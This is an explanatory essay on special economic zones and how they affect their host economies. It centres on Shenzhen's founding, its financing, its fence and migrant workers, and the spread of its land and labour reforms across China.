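# Special economic zones that outgrew and transformed their host economies

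## What a special economic zone is and how it can change its host country

A special economic zone is an area where the government applies different tax, trade, labour, land or company rules from those in the rest of the country. Governments set up zones to attract investors, create jobs and raise exports, and a few have used them to test policies before adopting them nationally. The most famous is Shenzhen, beside Hong Kong in southern China. The World Bank volume *Special Economic Zones* (Farole and Akinci, 2011) puts its population at 14 million thirty years after it became a zone. Most other zones never grew close to that size, and many had little effect on the host economy (the country's economy outside the zone).

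*Special Economic Zones*, a 2019 survey by UNCTAD, the United Nations agency for trade and development, defines a zone as a clearly marked area that has different rules from the rest of the economy and receives infrastructure support. Most counts of zones use a similar definition. Ordinary industrial parks do not qualify because their tenants pay the same taxes and duties as everyone else. UNCTAD also leaves out nearly 8,400 "free points", single factories that hold zone privileges wherever they are, such as the maquiladoras of Mexico. Most zones are small, about a square kilometre on average. A few cover whole cities or provinces, a form that began in China to pilot reforms.

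An export processing zone is a narrower kind of zone. Firms there import their inputs duty-free and must export most of what they make, usually 80 to 100 per cent, according to Bost's 2019 note *Special economic zones*. An enclave is a zone of any legal form that trades mainly with the outside world and has few ties to its host economy. Export processing zones easily become enclaves because their rules push output abroad, but a zone whose factories buy their cloth and parts from local firms is not an enclave.

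### A shirt factory between two borders

Every zone has two borders, a first line between the zone and foreign countries and a second line between the zone and the rest of its own country. A hypothetical shirt factory in an export processing zone illustrates what crosses each line.

Cloth worth $6 per shirt crosses the first line without duty. Boxes and electricity worth 50 cents come in over the second line, and customs treats them as exports from the host economy, though they may have travelled only a kilometre. Workers cross the second line each day and take home $1.50 in wages per shirt. The factory sells the shirt abroad for $10, which leaves $2 of profit. The owner can usually send that profit out of the country, since most zones put few limits on moving capital. It may well be untaxed too. Aliu, Mansour and Waerzeggers (2026), in *Special Economic Zones and How to Tax Them*, an International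 Monetary Fund (IMF) guide for governments, find that 64 per cent of zones offer every firm a full exemption from corporate income tax or a tax holiday. If the profit leaves untaxed, the host country records $10 of exports and keeps $2, from the wages, boxes and electricity.

If the factory sells the shirt in the host country instead, the shirt counts as an import when it crosses the second line. With a 20 per cent tariff on clothing, the duty is $2, the same as on a shirt from abroad. Without that rule, zone firms could undercut domestic shirtmakers who had paid duty on their cloth.

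### Where zones came from and how many there are

Free ports, where traders could land cargo and ship it on with little interference, go back centuries. Farole and Akinci date the modern version, which adds factories, to 1959, when Ireland opened an industrial free zone at Shannon. Bost also begins a list of the best-known export processing zones with Shannon, before Kaohsiung in Taiwan (1966) and Masan in South Korea (1970).

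In *A Global History of the Political Economy of Special Economic Zones*, Neveling uses archives and fieldwork in dozens of zones to trace special economic zones to Puerto Rico. In the late 1940s the island, a US territory, shifted its focus from local factories that replaced imports such as cement and shoes to attracting mainland manufacturers with tax holidays and subsidies. Their goods entered the US market free of duty. By 1955 the island's development corporation was celebrating its 400th factory, and the US government was flying in thousands of officials from newly independent countries to observe.

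Part of this dispute is about definitions. Puerto Rico's offer covered the whole island, with no boundary between the new factories and the rest of the economy, so it passes UNCTAD's test only if the host is the United States. Neveling's account of who learned from whom is the more convincing one. Shannon's chairman visited Puerto Rico and Panama before the Irish zone opened, and Arthur D. Little, the Boston firm that helped design and market Puerto Rico's programme, also advised Ireland. Shannon stayed small, with 8,000 workers at its peak. It owes much of its fame to the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, which promoted export processing zones from the late 1960s and trained hundreds of officials at Shannon, including Jiang Zemin, later China's leader.

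Aliu and colleagues put the number of zones today at over 6,000, up from 79 in 1975. UNCTAD counted 5,383 in 147 economies in 2019, nearly half of them in China. A figure of 7,000 also circulates. It comes from UNCTAD's *New global alliance of special economic zones to boost development* and seems to include about 1,000 science parks, which UNCTAD's *Working Together Through a Global Alliance of Special Economic Zones (GASEZ)* (2021) lists separately from 6,000 zones. Most science parks have no special rules. All these totals are uncertain. For example, UNCTAD counts 2,543 zones in China, while the database that Aliu and colleagues use has 1,305.

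Together, these zones directly employ 90 to 100 million people, less than 3 per cent of the world's workers. The IMF roughly estimates, from a limited number of countries, that zones produce 1 to 3 per cent of a country's output on average.

### Five channels from the zone to its host

**Local linkages** are zone firms' purchases from suppliers in the host economy and their sales to buyers there. In the shirt example they come to 50 cents. A supplier that wins zone orders gains income and a demanding customer. But the zone's rules put local suppliers at a disadvantage, because the factory can import cloth duty-free, while a local weaver may have paid tariffs on yarn and may wait months for a tax refund on what counts as an export. Trade rules abroad can also discourage linkages. Neveling points out that US tariff clauses favoured plants in Mexico that only part-processed goods, which left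 little reason to build a full production chain there. Aliu and colleagues report that joint ventures and low-technology factories buy more locally than high-technology ones, whose needs local firms often cannot meet. One global study, which used night-time lights to measure activity, also found that the gains around zones fall off sharply beyond 20 kilometres.

**Workers and wages.** Zone firms hire people from outside the zone, and if they pay more, employers in the host economy must raise wages or lose staff. Whether this happens depends on how many people are looking for work. The economist W. Arthur Lewis argued in 1954 that where a country has many underemployed workers, new industry can expand for a long time without pushing wages up. In such a country, a zone reduces unemployment but has little other effect on the labour market until fewer underemployed workers remain. Some zones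 have also drawn students out of high school and into factory jobs.

**Skills and technology.** A supervisor who learns to run a production line inside the zone can leave and start a firm outside it. Neveling thinks this hardly ever happens, because multinationals keep research, design and the capital-intensive steps at home and prefer a steady turnover of young workers with brief on-the-job training. This fits many garment zones, but Honduras is a partial exception. According to the account in Farole and Akinci, local entrepreneurs were central to bringing foreign investors into its free zones, so a domestic business class was present in the zones from early on.

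**Tax revenue and foreign currency.** Exports earn dollars that a government can use to pay for imports or service debt. The net earnings are what matter, which for the invented shirt are $2, not $10. The government also gives up tax revenue. India lost an estimated $3 billion in 2022 from its exemption for zone exporters, close to 3 per cent of its corporate tax revenue, and Poland lost over 6 per cent in 2018. These estimates are too high if the firms came only because of the exemption. Aliu and colleagues doubt that they did, since most evidence suggests that tax breaks rarely decide where a firm invests.

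A zone can change its host country when the government allows something there that it forbids elsewhere, watches what happens, and then allows it everywhere. Farole and Akinci describe China's large zones as laboratories where the state tested policies on foreign investment, land, labour and even prices. A zone can also hinder reform by giving exporters what they want, so that they stop pressing for change in the rest of the country. In Honduras, according to the same volume, the garment sector's privileges became a strong disincentive to reform.

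The first four channels grow with the zone because twice as many factories buy roughly twice as many boxes and pay twice as much in total wages. But a government that is willing to copy a zone's rules can do so even if the zone is small.

### Four outcomes

Zones end up in one of four positions relative to their hosts.

| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | The government adopts outside the zone rules that it first allowed only inside | China extended policies from its first zones to the rest of the economy |
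| Absorbed | The zone stops being distinct, because the host economy catches up or the government merges the two sets of rules | Mauritius brought its export firms and its other firms under common rules |
| Contained | The zone keeps operating but changes little outside its boundary | The Dominican Republic's zones created more than 100,000 factory jobs and remained enclaves |
| Closed | A government shuts the zone or withdraws its firms | South Korea ordered its companies out of Kaesong, a zone in North Korea |

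A zone can move from one position to another. In particular, a zone whose rules spread to the rest of the country tends to be absorbed, because those rules no longer make it special.

Zones can produce a large share of a country's exports without transforming its economy. At their peak, the Dominican Republic's zones produced about 7.5 per cent of national output, and zones have supplied around half of the country's exports, yet Farole and Akinci give them as a standard example of zones that did not bring dramatic structural change. Shenzhen produces only a few per cent of China's output, but its rules spread nationwide. Saying that a zone "outgrew" its host could therefore mean either that it came to produce a large share of the country's output or that the country adopted its rules.

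### The arithmetic of size

How fast a zone's share can rise follows from two growth rates. Let R be the zone's output divided by the host's. If the zone grows at rate z and the host at rate h, then each year

R (next year) = R (this year) × (1 + z) / (1 + h)

Suppose a zone produces 0.1 per cent of national output and grows 25 per cent a year, while the rest of the economy grows 8 per cent. The zone's doubling time is just over three years, and the rest of the economy's is nine. R, the ratio of the zone's output to the rest of the economy's, starts at 0.1/99.9, or about 0.001, and grows each year by a factor of 1.25/1.08, or about 1.157.

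For the zone to produce a tenth of national output, R, the ratio of its output to the rest of the country's, must rise from 1/999 to 10/90, a 111-fold increase. If R grows 15.7% a year, that takes about 32 years (ln 111 / ln 1.157). For the zone to produce half, R must reach 1, a 999-fold increase, which takes about 47 years.

The zone's effect on national growth is small at first and then rises quickly. After 16 years the zone still produces only about 1 per cent of national output, and national growth has barely moved from 8 per cent. Growth reaches 9.7 per cent when the zone produces a tenth of output and 16.5 per cent when it produces half. The zone's share takes only 15 years to rise from a tenth to a half.

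The weak assumption in this example is that the gap in growth rates lasts. Growing at 25 per cent a year for 32 years would multiply the zone's output by roughly 1,260, and the zone would need enough land, workers, power and customers to support that growth. If it grew at only 12 per cent from the start, it would take about 130 years, rather than 32, to reach a tenth of national output.

A zone may also speed up its host's growth. If its suppliers, its trained workers and the rules the host copies from it raise the host's growth from 8 to 12 per cent a year, a zone that still grows at 25 per cent needs about 43 years to reach a tenth of the host's economy, 11 more than at the host's old rate.

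## How Shenzhen grew

Until 1979 Shenzhen was Bao'an County, a poor farming district on the Chinese side of the Hong Kong border. Dirt roads connected its markets, and most people walked. The area was far from empty, since about 312,600 people held household registration there at the end of 1979 (O'Donnell, Wong and Bach, 2017, *Learning from Shenzhen*).

### The request and the choice of site

Guangdong, the province that borders Hong Kong, asked for the zones. Early in 1979 its leaders were drafting a report proposing new export bases, and in February Wu Nansheng, a senior provincial official, insisted that it include Shantou, an old port farther up the coast. Central leaders welcomed the report at a meeting that April but could not agree whether to call the places export processing zones, free trade zones or special zones. Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, chose the name "special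 zones", after areas the Communists had governed during the civil war. He also said the central government had no money for the new zones, according to *The rocky start of transformation*, a short history of the founding.

In July 1979 the central government let Guangdong and neighbouring Fujian adopt "special policies and flexible measures". By August 1980 it had designated Shenzhen, Zhuhai and Shantou as special economic zones, and Xiamen in Fujian followed in October (Zeng, 2012, *China's Special Economic Zones and Industrial Clusters*).

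In 1979, before the zone was designated, China Merchants began building an industrial park at Shekou, on a peninsula in the west of what became the zone. The company was under the national Ministry of Transport and had an arm in Hong Kong. The park's director was Yuan Geng, a former soldier who had spent years in foreign affairs. The park was inside the zone, but the ministry oversaw it, so the Shenzhen government had no authority over it. China Merchants planned the streets and built schools and hospitals itself because no local government existed to do so. In 1980 Yuan won permission to recruit his own staff instead of taking whomever the ministry assigned.

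In 1980 Shantou looked like the better site. *广东经济特区成立 40 周年发展成就* (Zhang, Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2020), a review of the zones' first forty years by Guangdong's statisticians, reports that Shantou produced 1.08 billion yuan of output that year and exported $251 million of goods, while Shenzhen produced 270 million yuan and exported $11 million. Shenzhen had little besides spare land, while Shantou had a port and plenty of workers, which is why Wu argued for it.

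The case for Shenzhen was partly about containment. CUHK Bulletin (1985), a publication of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, describes a belief that the zones were a foreign system and should be kept away from large cities, in places where the government could watch who went in and out. Beijing chose some sites that fit this belief and others that didn't, so that it could test several models at once. Shenzhen's weakness also made experiments there less risky. If the zone failed, China would lose a county that produced 0.06 per cent of national output. And because Shenzhen had no working city government, its first officials could invent procedures that would have met resistance in an established city.

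### How an early factory worked

Zhang and colleagues describe the arrangement with the catchphrase "shop in front, factory behind", where Hong Kong was the shop and Shenzhen the factory. For example, a hypothetical Hong Kong company in the late 1980s might take an order for 50,000 radios from an American retailer and have them made in Shenzhen.

The company first needs a site. From November 1981 investors could apply to the zone for a land use certificate, which lasted 20 to 50 years depending on the industry, while the state kept ownership of the land. Industrial land cost 10 to 30 yuan per square metre a year, so a plot of 2,000 square metres cost 20,000 to 60,000 yuan a year, or $4,000 to $12,000 at Zeng's conversion rate. The company then trucks in machines, circuit boards and plastic from Hong Kong, which cross the first line duty-free because they will be used in production.

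Next the factory hires workers, and those from outside the zone need a pass to cross the second line. *The Spatial Effects of Labor Mobility Restrictions* (Gu, Hu and Li, 2026) describes the procedure under rules from 1986. The factory writes a letter of introduction. The worker, who may live in a village several provinces away, takes it to the county police, which issues a border pass that generally lasts less than a year. At the factory she signs a fixed-term contract, under which the company can discipline or dismiss her. State enterprises in the rest of China had mostly offered jobs for life.

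The finished radios go back to Hong Kong, and from there to the retailer. To sell some of them in Chinese shops, the company needs official approval and must clear them through customs. It pays 15 per cent tax on its profit, less if it reinvests in the zone, and it can send the rest home.

China earns only wages, rent, tax and perhaps payment for electricity from the radios. Shenzhen was therefore close to an enclave, and Zhang and colleagues confirm that such low-end processing dominated the zones' trade until 1992. Even so, Shenzhen's exports rose from $11 million in 1980 to $8.2 billion in 1990.

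Hong Kong supplied most of the investment. By Zeng's figures, Shenzhen received 50.6 per cent of all foreign direct investment in China in 1981, and the CUHK Bulletin reported in 1985 that the bulk of Shenzhen's investment still came through Hong Kong. The 1981 share is less impressive than it looks, because China had only just reopened to foreign capital and few other places could take any. The four zones' combined share fell from nearly 60 per cent in 1981 to 26 per cent in 1984. Still, few zones anywhere have shared a border with a neighbour that had factories to move and buyers to serve.

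### Who paid for the roads and power lines

Deng had meant his remark about money almost literally. The central government budgeted 30 million yuan for infrastructure, about the same as the city's entire public revenue in 1980. Luo Jinxing, deputy head of the city's housing authority, estimated that 4 square kilometres around Luohu, beside the railway crossing, would need 1 billion yuan.

Luo went to Hong Kong investors for the difference. On 1 January 1980 he signed an agreement with one of them, Liu Tianjiu, to build China's first commercial housing estate since Mao's death. The city took 85 per cent of the profit and Liu took 15, and the first two phases earned the city 5 million yuan. O'Donnell and colleagues write that such deals were unconstitutional at the time. The city legalised them in a development plan of November 1982, under its first mayor, Liang Xiang.

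A rough calculation shows why housing and offices mattered so much. At factory rents of 10 to 30 yuan per square metre a year, the city would have needed between 8 and 25 years to recover Luo's estimated cost of 250 yuan per square metre, even if it had leased out all the land and left no room for roads. Commercial land, at 70 to 200 yuan a year, would have covered the cost in less than four years. Because the city had to finance itself, it had good reason to build more than factories, and Zeng counts land fees as an important early source of money for infrastructure.

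Between 1980 and 1985 Shenzhen raised almost 6 billion yuan for roads, water and power, with or without official approval. Wang Xu (2023), in a *China Daily* history of the zone, puts Shenzhen's total output in 1985 at 3.9 billion yuan. The city's public revenue was still only 2.2 billion in 1990, so most of the 6 billion must have come from outside its budget.

### The second line

The zone covered 327.5 square kilometres in the south of the municipality, about a sixth of its present area. The government built a 2.8-metre-high fence between the zone and the rest of China to enforce the difference in rules. Work began in June 1982, and the control line went into full operation on 1 April 1986 with 84.6 kilometres of barbed wire, a patrol road, 17 checkpoints and 23 gates for farmers whose fields lay on the other side, according to Shenzhen Government Online's *Construction of the Shenzhen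 Special Economic Zone control line* (2022).

Customs officers inspected goods leaving the zone, as at any second line. Officials also used the line to limit the number of migrants who reached the Hong Kong border, so Chinese citizens needed a border pass to enter the zone. Bus passengers had to get off at the checkpoint, walk through an inspection hall and reboard on the other side.

The zone's growth spread beyond its fence. Gu and colleagues mapped about 5.5 million company registrations onto 500-metre squares and compared squares on either side of the fence. Between 19 and 66 per cent more new firms registered just outside than just inside, depending on how the statistical model treats distance, even though the zone offered better tax and customs terms. Employment just outside was roughly double the level just inside in 2004, 2008 and 2013. The gap was widest in labour-intensive industries.

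The most likely explanation is that a factory outside the fence could hire people who had no border pass and still reach the zone's suppliers and Hong Kong's port by truck. Mountains along parts of the line could also have caused the gap, but the authors found a larger jump in the flat west of the city than in the hilly east. The company registrations run from 1970 to 2020, but the employment figures start only in 2004, after the authorities had eased the pass rules. Even so, many employers evidently valued access to labour more than the zone's privileges.

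The fence between the zone and the rest of the city gradually lost its purpose. From 2003 mainland residents could get a one-year pass with an identity card and no factory letter, and from 2005 they usually needed only the card. In 2008 a national law set a single company tax rate of 25 per cent, and the zone's lower rate began to disappear. In 2010 the State Council, China's cabinet, extended the zone to the whole city, so the fence now divided one part of the zone from another. It still obstructed traffic, and in 2013 people made 5 million crossings a day through its checkpoints.

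The authorities moved the zone's guards to other posts in 2014, according to Yicai Global's *China to Destroy Shenzhen Special Economic Zone Wall to Foster Local Development*. A directive of 6 January 2018 formally abolished the zone's boundary. Leng notes in *Bring down that wall* that the barrier had come down two years before.

### Workers without full rights

A border pass let a worker enter the zone but did not make her a resident of Shenzhen. China registers each household in a home town or village, and this registration, known as hukou, largely decides where a family can claim schooling, health care and other public services. Migrants kept the registration of the place they had left, but in 1985 Shenzhen introduced temporary residence permits that allowed them to live in the city legally.

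Skilled recruits had better terms than assembly workers, who got a contract and often a dormitory bed. Zeng lists housing, subsidies for children's education and help transferring household registration among the benefits China's zones used to attract skilled workers.

This arrangement made growth cheaper for the city. Migrants arrived at working age, after other counties had paid for their childhood and schooling, and many went home before they needed a pension or much medical care. Employers also had more power over migrants, whose right to be in the zone depended on a job and a pass that expired within a year. But migrants could earn more than at home, and the money they sent back was one of the few direct links between the early factories and the interior.

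Shenzhen's residents are still divided by registration, though the fence is gone. In 2022 the city had 17.66 million permanent residents, of whom only 5.83 million, or 33 per cent, held Shenzhen registration, according to Wang Songsong's *Shenzhen reports decrease in population* (2023). Factory work there has become less attractive. In the South China Morning Post's *Inside China's test zone*, Wu Ming, a bank employee who arrived in 1983, says few factory workers want to come any more because they can earn as much in smaller cities and pay less rent. This is one man's impression, but it fits the figures for output per head below.

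### Smuggling, currency dealing and the critics

A zone with lower duties than its surroundings gives people a reason to evade duty. Suppose a television costs 500 yuan in Hong Kong and the import duty is 50 per cent. Anyone who brings it in duty-free and smuggles it across the second line can undercut the legal importer by up to 250 yuan. Factories have the same incentive to import materials duty-free for export goods and then sell them in the interior.

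Smuggling from Hong Kong began before the zone had a government. O'Donnell and colleagues describe residents who used cross-border work permits to take forbidden jobs in Hong Kong, then smuggled back consumer goods not yet sold on the mainland. Gu and colleagues write that the checkpoints were set up partly to prevent smuggling. The amount that got through is hard to know because smugglers did not report it.

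Currency was a similar problem. The yuan was not freely convertible, while Hong Kong dollars could buy imports, so people who could get dollars at the official rate could resell them for more. Guangdong proposed a separate currency for the zones, as a history on the Marxism Research Network describes, but China never issued it.

Some party elders were more troubled by the zone's legal business than by its smuggling. Chen Yun and Bo Yibo feared that foreign investment and private profit would turn China capitalist. Deng toured Shenzhen in early 1984 and answered them that February in a speech, *Make a Success of Special Economic Zones* (Deng, 1984), which said the guideline was "to open and not to close". He also wrote an inscription declaring the policy correct, and according to Wang Xu those words ended the debate.

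Criticism continued in 1985, when the *Shekou Bulletin News* printed an anonymous letter attacking Yuan Geng's management of the industrial park. The writer complained of growing red tape, foreign factories that were mostly polluting or labour-intensive, pay that bore little relation to effort, and poor planning for a population that was growing too fast. Yuan approved the letter himself and ruled that the paper could in future criticise him without asking permission, as long as it did not criticise the party.

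The zone had wide freedom over land, wages and contracts, but Beijing could withdraw political freedom there whenever it chose. In October 1986 the *Shenzhen Youth Herald* published an article supporting Deng's retirement, and in the crackdown of 1987 the authorities closed the paper and banned its editor from journalism for life. Liang Xiang later lost his post, and Yuan lost his influence.

### How large Shenzhen became

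Shenzhen's output grew 58 per cent a year from 1980 to 1984, by Zeng's figures, compared with roughly 10 per cent for China as a whole. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Shenzhen's output grew an average of 20.7 per cent a year after inflation from 1980 to 2019, enough to double every 3.7 years. Output in 2019 was 1,519 times its 1980 level.

| Year | Population (millions) | Output (billion yuan, current prices) | Share of China's output |
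|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.06% |
| 1990 | 1.5 | 17.2 | 0.9% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 221.9 | 2.2% |
| 2010 | 10.4 | 1,006.9 | 2.5% |
| 2024 | 18.0 | 3,680 | about 2.7% |

Output figures up to 2010 come from Zhang and colleagues, and the 2024 figure comes from Shenzhen Daily's *SZ leads China's top cities in annual GDP growth* (2025). The shares up to 2010 use national totals from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Gross Domestic Product* series, and the 2024 share uses an estimate of the national total. The 1980 and 1990 populations are output divided by output per head. The 2000 and 2010 populations are census counts taken from City Population's *Shēnzhèn Shì*, and the 2024 population comes from Shenzhen Statistics Bureau's *2024 年深圳市社会性别统计报告* (2025). The World Bank's figure of 14 million people after thirty years is well above the 2010 census count, probably because it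 includes short-stay workers whom the census left out.

All the numbers in the table cover the entire municipality, most of which lay outside the zone's fence before 2010. They therefore include factories outside the zone, and the zone's own share of national output was even smaller.

Shenzhen grew largely because people moved there. Its output per head was already 1.8 times the national average in 1980 (835 yuan against 463) and is about twice the average today. Over the same period, the city's share of national output rose some 45-fold, nearly all of it because its share of the population grew. Shenzhen had 18.25 million people at the end of 2025, according to Caixin Global's *Shenzhen Defies China's Demographic Slump With Continued Population Growth* (2026).

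The ratio of Shenzhen's output per head to Guangdong's rose from 1.7 in 1980 to 4.5 in 1990, then fell to 2.6 by 2000 and 2.2 by 2010. Shenzhen kept growing quickly after 1990, but the province around it grew quickly too.

Shenzhen produced about 1 per cent of Guangdong's output in 1980 and a quarter of it in 2019. Its share of national output stayed far smaller. In 1990 that share was 0.9 per cent, so growth at Shenzhen's long-run average of 20.7 per cent a year would have added about 0.2 percentage points to national growth. The national economy grew by an average of more than 9 per cent a year over three decades.

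Shenzhen is not about to outgrow the national economy. It grew 5.5 per cent a year from 2020 to 2024, and the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026) puts national growth in 2025 at 5.0 per cent. If a gap of half a percentage point lasted, Shenzhen would take about 275 years to reach a tenth of national output.

Shenzhen probably influenced the rest of China because other places copied its rules. Its economy was too small to explain that influence. When Beijing began to open more coastal cities to foreign investors in 1984, Shenzhen still produced well under 1 per cent of national output, and its factories bought little from the interior.

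## How Shenzhen's rules reached the rest of China

In the early 1980s a worker in a Chinese state factory usually held the job for life, and the constitution barred anyone from selling or leasing land. Both rules changed nationwide after Shenzhen tried alternatives. A general statute on labour contracts came fourteen years after the first trials, while the constitution allowed payment for land after six. Shenzhen deserves much more credit for the land change than for the labour change.

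### Labour contracts

Before the reforms, city labour bureaus assigned school leavers to state enterprises, which they were not free to leave. In return, the enterprises provided housing, schooling, medical care and a pension, an arrangement called the iron rice bowl. From 1980, Shenzhen's regulations let foreign-invested firms hire workers on contracts instead, according to Biddulph's essay on the history of China's labour law, *One Law to Rule Them All*.

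Other cities were also trying out labour contracts. *Labor Reform in the Workers' State* (Josephs 1988), based partly on interviews with officials, managers and workers, dates the first contracts in Shanghai to 1980 as well, in Beijing to 1981 and in the port of Qingdao to 1982. Contract work was also older than the zones. Deng and Liu Shaoqi, then one of China's top leaders, had promoted it in the 1960s, until the Cultural Revolution ended the programme.

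In February 1983 the Ministry of Labour and Personnel urged the whole country to try labour contracts but set no penalty for ignoring the advice. By June 1984 every province had some contract workers, about 650,000 nationwide. Four binding State Council regulations on contracts, hiring, dismissal and unemployment insurance took effect on 1 October 1986. They required state enterprises to put new recruits on contracts, while existing employees kept their permanent jobs.

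The rule on labour contracts needed more support outside the zone than inside it. When a Shenzhen factory let a migrant go, it could rely on her home village to support her. When a Shanghai enterprise did not renew a contract, the city had an unemployed resident who could no longer count on one employer for a pension. The 1983 notice therefore called for local pension funds, into which each employer would pay in proportion to the worker's years there. It also gave local "labour service companies" the job of retraining and supporting people between contracts. Workers with rural registration got no such help and were told to return to their villages.

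Opponents argued that a contract turned labour into a commodity, which was Marx's complaint about capitalism. They also held that state workers, officially "masters of the enterprise", should not have to bargain for a job. Supporters answered that a worker could own his labour and still be a co-owner of the factory. Josephs found that local resistance was more practical, with labour officials and managers enforcing the rules weakly because they feared unemployment and unrest. Qian (2002), in *How Reform Worked in China*, reports that about 84 million of the 112 million state-sector employees still had permanent jobs in 1994, which means only about a quarter were on contracts eight years after the national rules.

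By that time foreign firms, state firms, private firms and rural firms all had different labour rules. The Labour Law of 1994, which took effect on 1 January 1995 after thirty drafts, put them under a common framework. Biddulph writes that labour unrest and a series of workplace disasters in 1993 were the final impetus for the law. It made the individual contract the basis of employment everywhere, which disappointed those who wanted workers' congresses to share in running enterprises. It also added protections, including minimum wages and a 44-hour week, and limited probation to six months (National People's Congress 1994). The law therefore most resembles Shenzhen's early rules in letting employers hire for a fixed term, while its protections had other origins.

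### Selling the right to use land

China's land rules can be traced more directly to Shenzhen. The city began charging an annual fee for land in 1982, according to Zhu (1994), while users elsewhere in China still got it free. The fee brought in money slowly, whereas Hong Kong, across the river, raised large sums by selling leases. Shenzhen's officials decided to copy Hong Kong, but they needed an argument that would satisfy a socialist government. Leng recounts in the South China Morning Post that they found one in Friedrich Engels, who had written that abolishing private ownership of land did not require abolishing rent. The state would keep the land and sell only the right to use it for a fixed term.

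The history site Our China Story dates the new system to September 1987, when the city began to let users acquire land rights by agreement, tender or auction. On 1 December, the city held the first public land auction in the People's Republic. According to the Shenzhen government, the plot sold for 5.25 million yuan. The buyer was the Shenzhen Special Economic Zone Real Estate Company, a city-owned developer that Luo Jinxing had set up to build housing with Hong Kong partners.

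The city had invited dozens of senior officials, mayors and journalists to watch. On 29 December the Guangdong Provincial People's Congress adopted land regulations for the zone that let leaseholders transfer, mortgage or bequeath their leases. On 12 April 1988 the National People's Congress amended the constitution to say that the right to use land could be transferred in accordance with the law. The same amendment gave private businesses constitutional protection for the first time since the reforms began (translated in CECC, *1988 Amendment to the Constitution of the People's Republic of China*, 1988).

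The amendment came only 19 weeks after the auction, too soon for anyone to have learned much about how a land market works, such as whether buyers would build on their plots or hoard them. Six years of fees had already given Beijing some evidence that foreign investors would pay for land. The auction mainly showed other mayors how much cash a single plot could raise, and its audience was in a position to press for the law to change.

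Shenzhen's part in other reforms is smaller or harder to establish. *Shenzhen's astonishing path to development provides food for thought* (Lan, 2020), an article in the official magazine Beijing Review, lists the first stock issuance and the first joint-stock company among the city's achievements. But Shanghai and Shenzhen both opened stock exchanges around the end of 1990, so neither can be credited with testing the idea for the other. The zones also freed many prices early, but China's national price reform began by adding market prices to planned ones in farming and heavy industry, a method that did not depend on the zones.

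### From four zones to the coast, and the crisis of 1985

Beijing widened the policy in steps. In February 1984, in the same talk in which he defended Shenzhen, Deng proposed opening more ports, such as Dalian and Qingdao, on similar terms. "We wouldn't call them special economic zones," he added. Leaving out the name avoided another argument about whether a socialist country should have such zones. A meeting in Beijing that spring chose fourteen coastal cities to open.

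That argument had nearly gone the other way two years earlier. Chen Yun, the party elder with the most authority on economic policy, sent every province a paper on the origins of the foreign concessions, the districts of Chinese cities that foreign powers had once governed. In a covering note, he told officials to watch for the same problem in the zones. Wang Shuo (2013) adds in *中國經濟特區成敗*, a history of the dispute, that Chen had serious doubts about the zones but did not reject them outright. The debate peaked at a February 1982 meeting on Guangdong and Fujian. Deng disliked the meeting's tone and deliberately kept quiet.

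More serious trouble came in 1985, caused more by money than by doctrine. In late 1984 China's banks lent too freely, and traders found they could make quick fortunes by importing goods with scarce foreign currency and selling them inland. The country lost about a third of its foreign currency reserves in six months. Shenzhen was an obvious suspect because its merchants dealt in imports and bank loans had paid for 44 per cent of its construction in 1984. In February 1985 the Hong Kong scholar Chen Wenhong argued in the magazine *Wide Angle* that the city lived mainly by using its privileges to earn money from the rest of China. He thought other coastal cities should treat it as a warning.

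Leaders in Beijing began to say similar things. Yao Yilin, the vice-premier in charge of finance, told Shenzhen in April that the state could not keep it alive with blood transfusions and it was time to pull out the needle. In June Deng told Algerian visitors that the zone was an experiment and that failure would be a lesson too. Foreign newspapers took this as a retreat. In August he tried to correct that impression, saying that the policy was right, that the zone was still an experiment, and that the two statements did not conflict.

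By the end of 1985 ministries had issued 41 documents subjecting the zones to national controls, which cut back many of Shenzhen's special powers and cancelled some. Hotels were four-fifths empty. Early in 1986 the city halted or postponed 804 building projects, including 51 towers of more than eighteen storeys. Liang Xiang lost his post as mayor and then as party secretary. The State Council also narrowed the coastal opening to four of the fourteen cities, Shanghai, Tianjin, Dalian and Guangzhou, and told the rest to slow down.

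The leaders in Wang Shuo's account did not propose closing Shenzhen, but the zone was in danger of losing its privileges through a series of documents while keeping its name. Concern about Hong Kong gave Beijing a reason not to go that far. Gu Mu, the central leader responsible for the zones, warned in February 1985 that Shenzhen's failure would damage the recovery of Hong Kong, whose people were watching how China treated capitalists in Shenzhen.

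Luck also helped Shenzhen. In 1986 the Japanese yen and the Taiwan dollar rose, which made Hong Kong firms' goods comparatively cheaper, and their factories across the border received many more orders. Shenzhen stopped insisting on advanced technology and welcomed simple processing work, whose export earnings rose 89 per cent that year. Beijing also loosened credit. In June 1987 Deng declared that all doubts about the zones could end.

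In 1990 Beijing gave Pudong, the farmland across the river from central Shanghai, its own package of privileges. Deng visited the city early in 1991 and regretted the delay. Deng (1991) explains in *Remarks Made During An Inspection Tour of Shanghai* that the leadership had picked the first four zones because they were beside Hong Kong or Macao or in districts with many emigrants abroad, and had overlooked Shanghai's skilled people. In January 1992, aged 87, he toured the south again. He praised Shenzhen for daring to try things and criticised officials who put stability ahead of growth. That October the party congress adopted the "socialist market economy" as its goal.

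Foreign investment rose sharply in 1993. By then, rules that had been limited to the special zones in 1982 were available in much of the country. Several things changed in 1992 and 1993, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from Deng Xiaoping's 1992 southern tour, but the party had stopped arguing in public about whether the zones were capitalist.

### Reform without losers

The 1985 episode also helps explain why trials inside a boundary usually met little resistance. A foreign factory on Shenzhen farmland had never had permanent workers, so it took nobody's permanent job away. Leaders could also call the zone an experiment, so they did not have to agree on whether it was socialist. Resistance grew when people beyond the second line found that they were paying for Shenzhen through bank loans and lost foreign currency.

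"Reform without Losers", a paper by the economists Lawrence Lau, Yingyi Qian and Gérard Roland, formalises this kind of reform as it applied to prices. In Qian's summary, producers under China's "dual track" kept delivering fixed quantities at plan prices and could sell anything beyond that at market prices.

A hypothetical factory must deliver 100 units to planned buyers at 10 yuan each. The first 100 units cost 8 yuan each to make, the next 50 cost 12 each, and any more would cost over 15. The market price is 15.

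| | Units made | Planned buyers pay | Factory's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 100 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Dual track | 150 | 1,000 | 350 |
| All prices free | 150 | 1,500 | 850 |

With both tracks, the factory makes 50 extra units and earns 3 yuan on each. The planned buyers lose nothing because they pay the same price as before. The buyers of the extra units gain too, since they got none before and choose to pay 15 yuan a unit.

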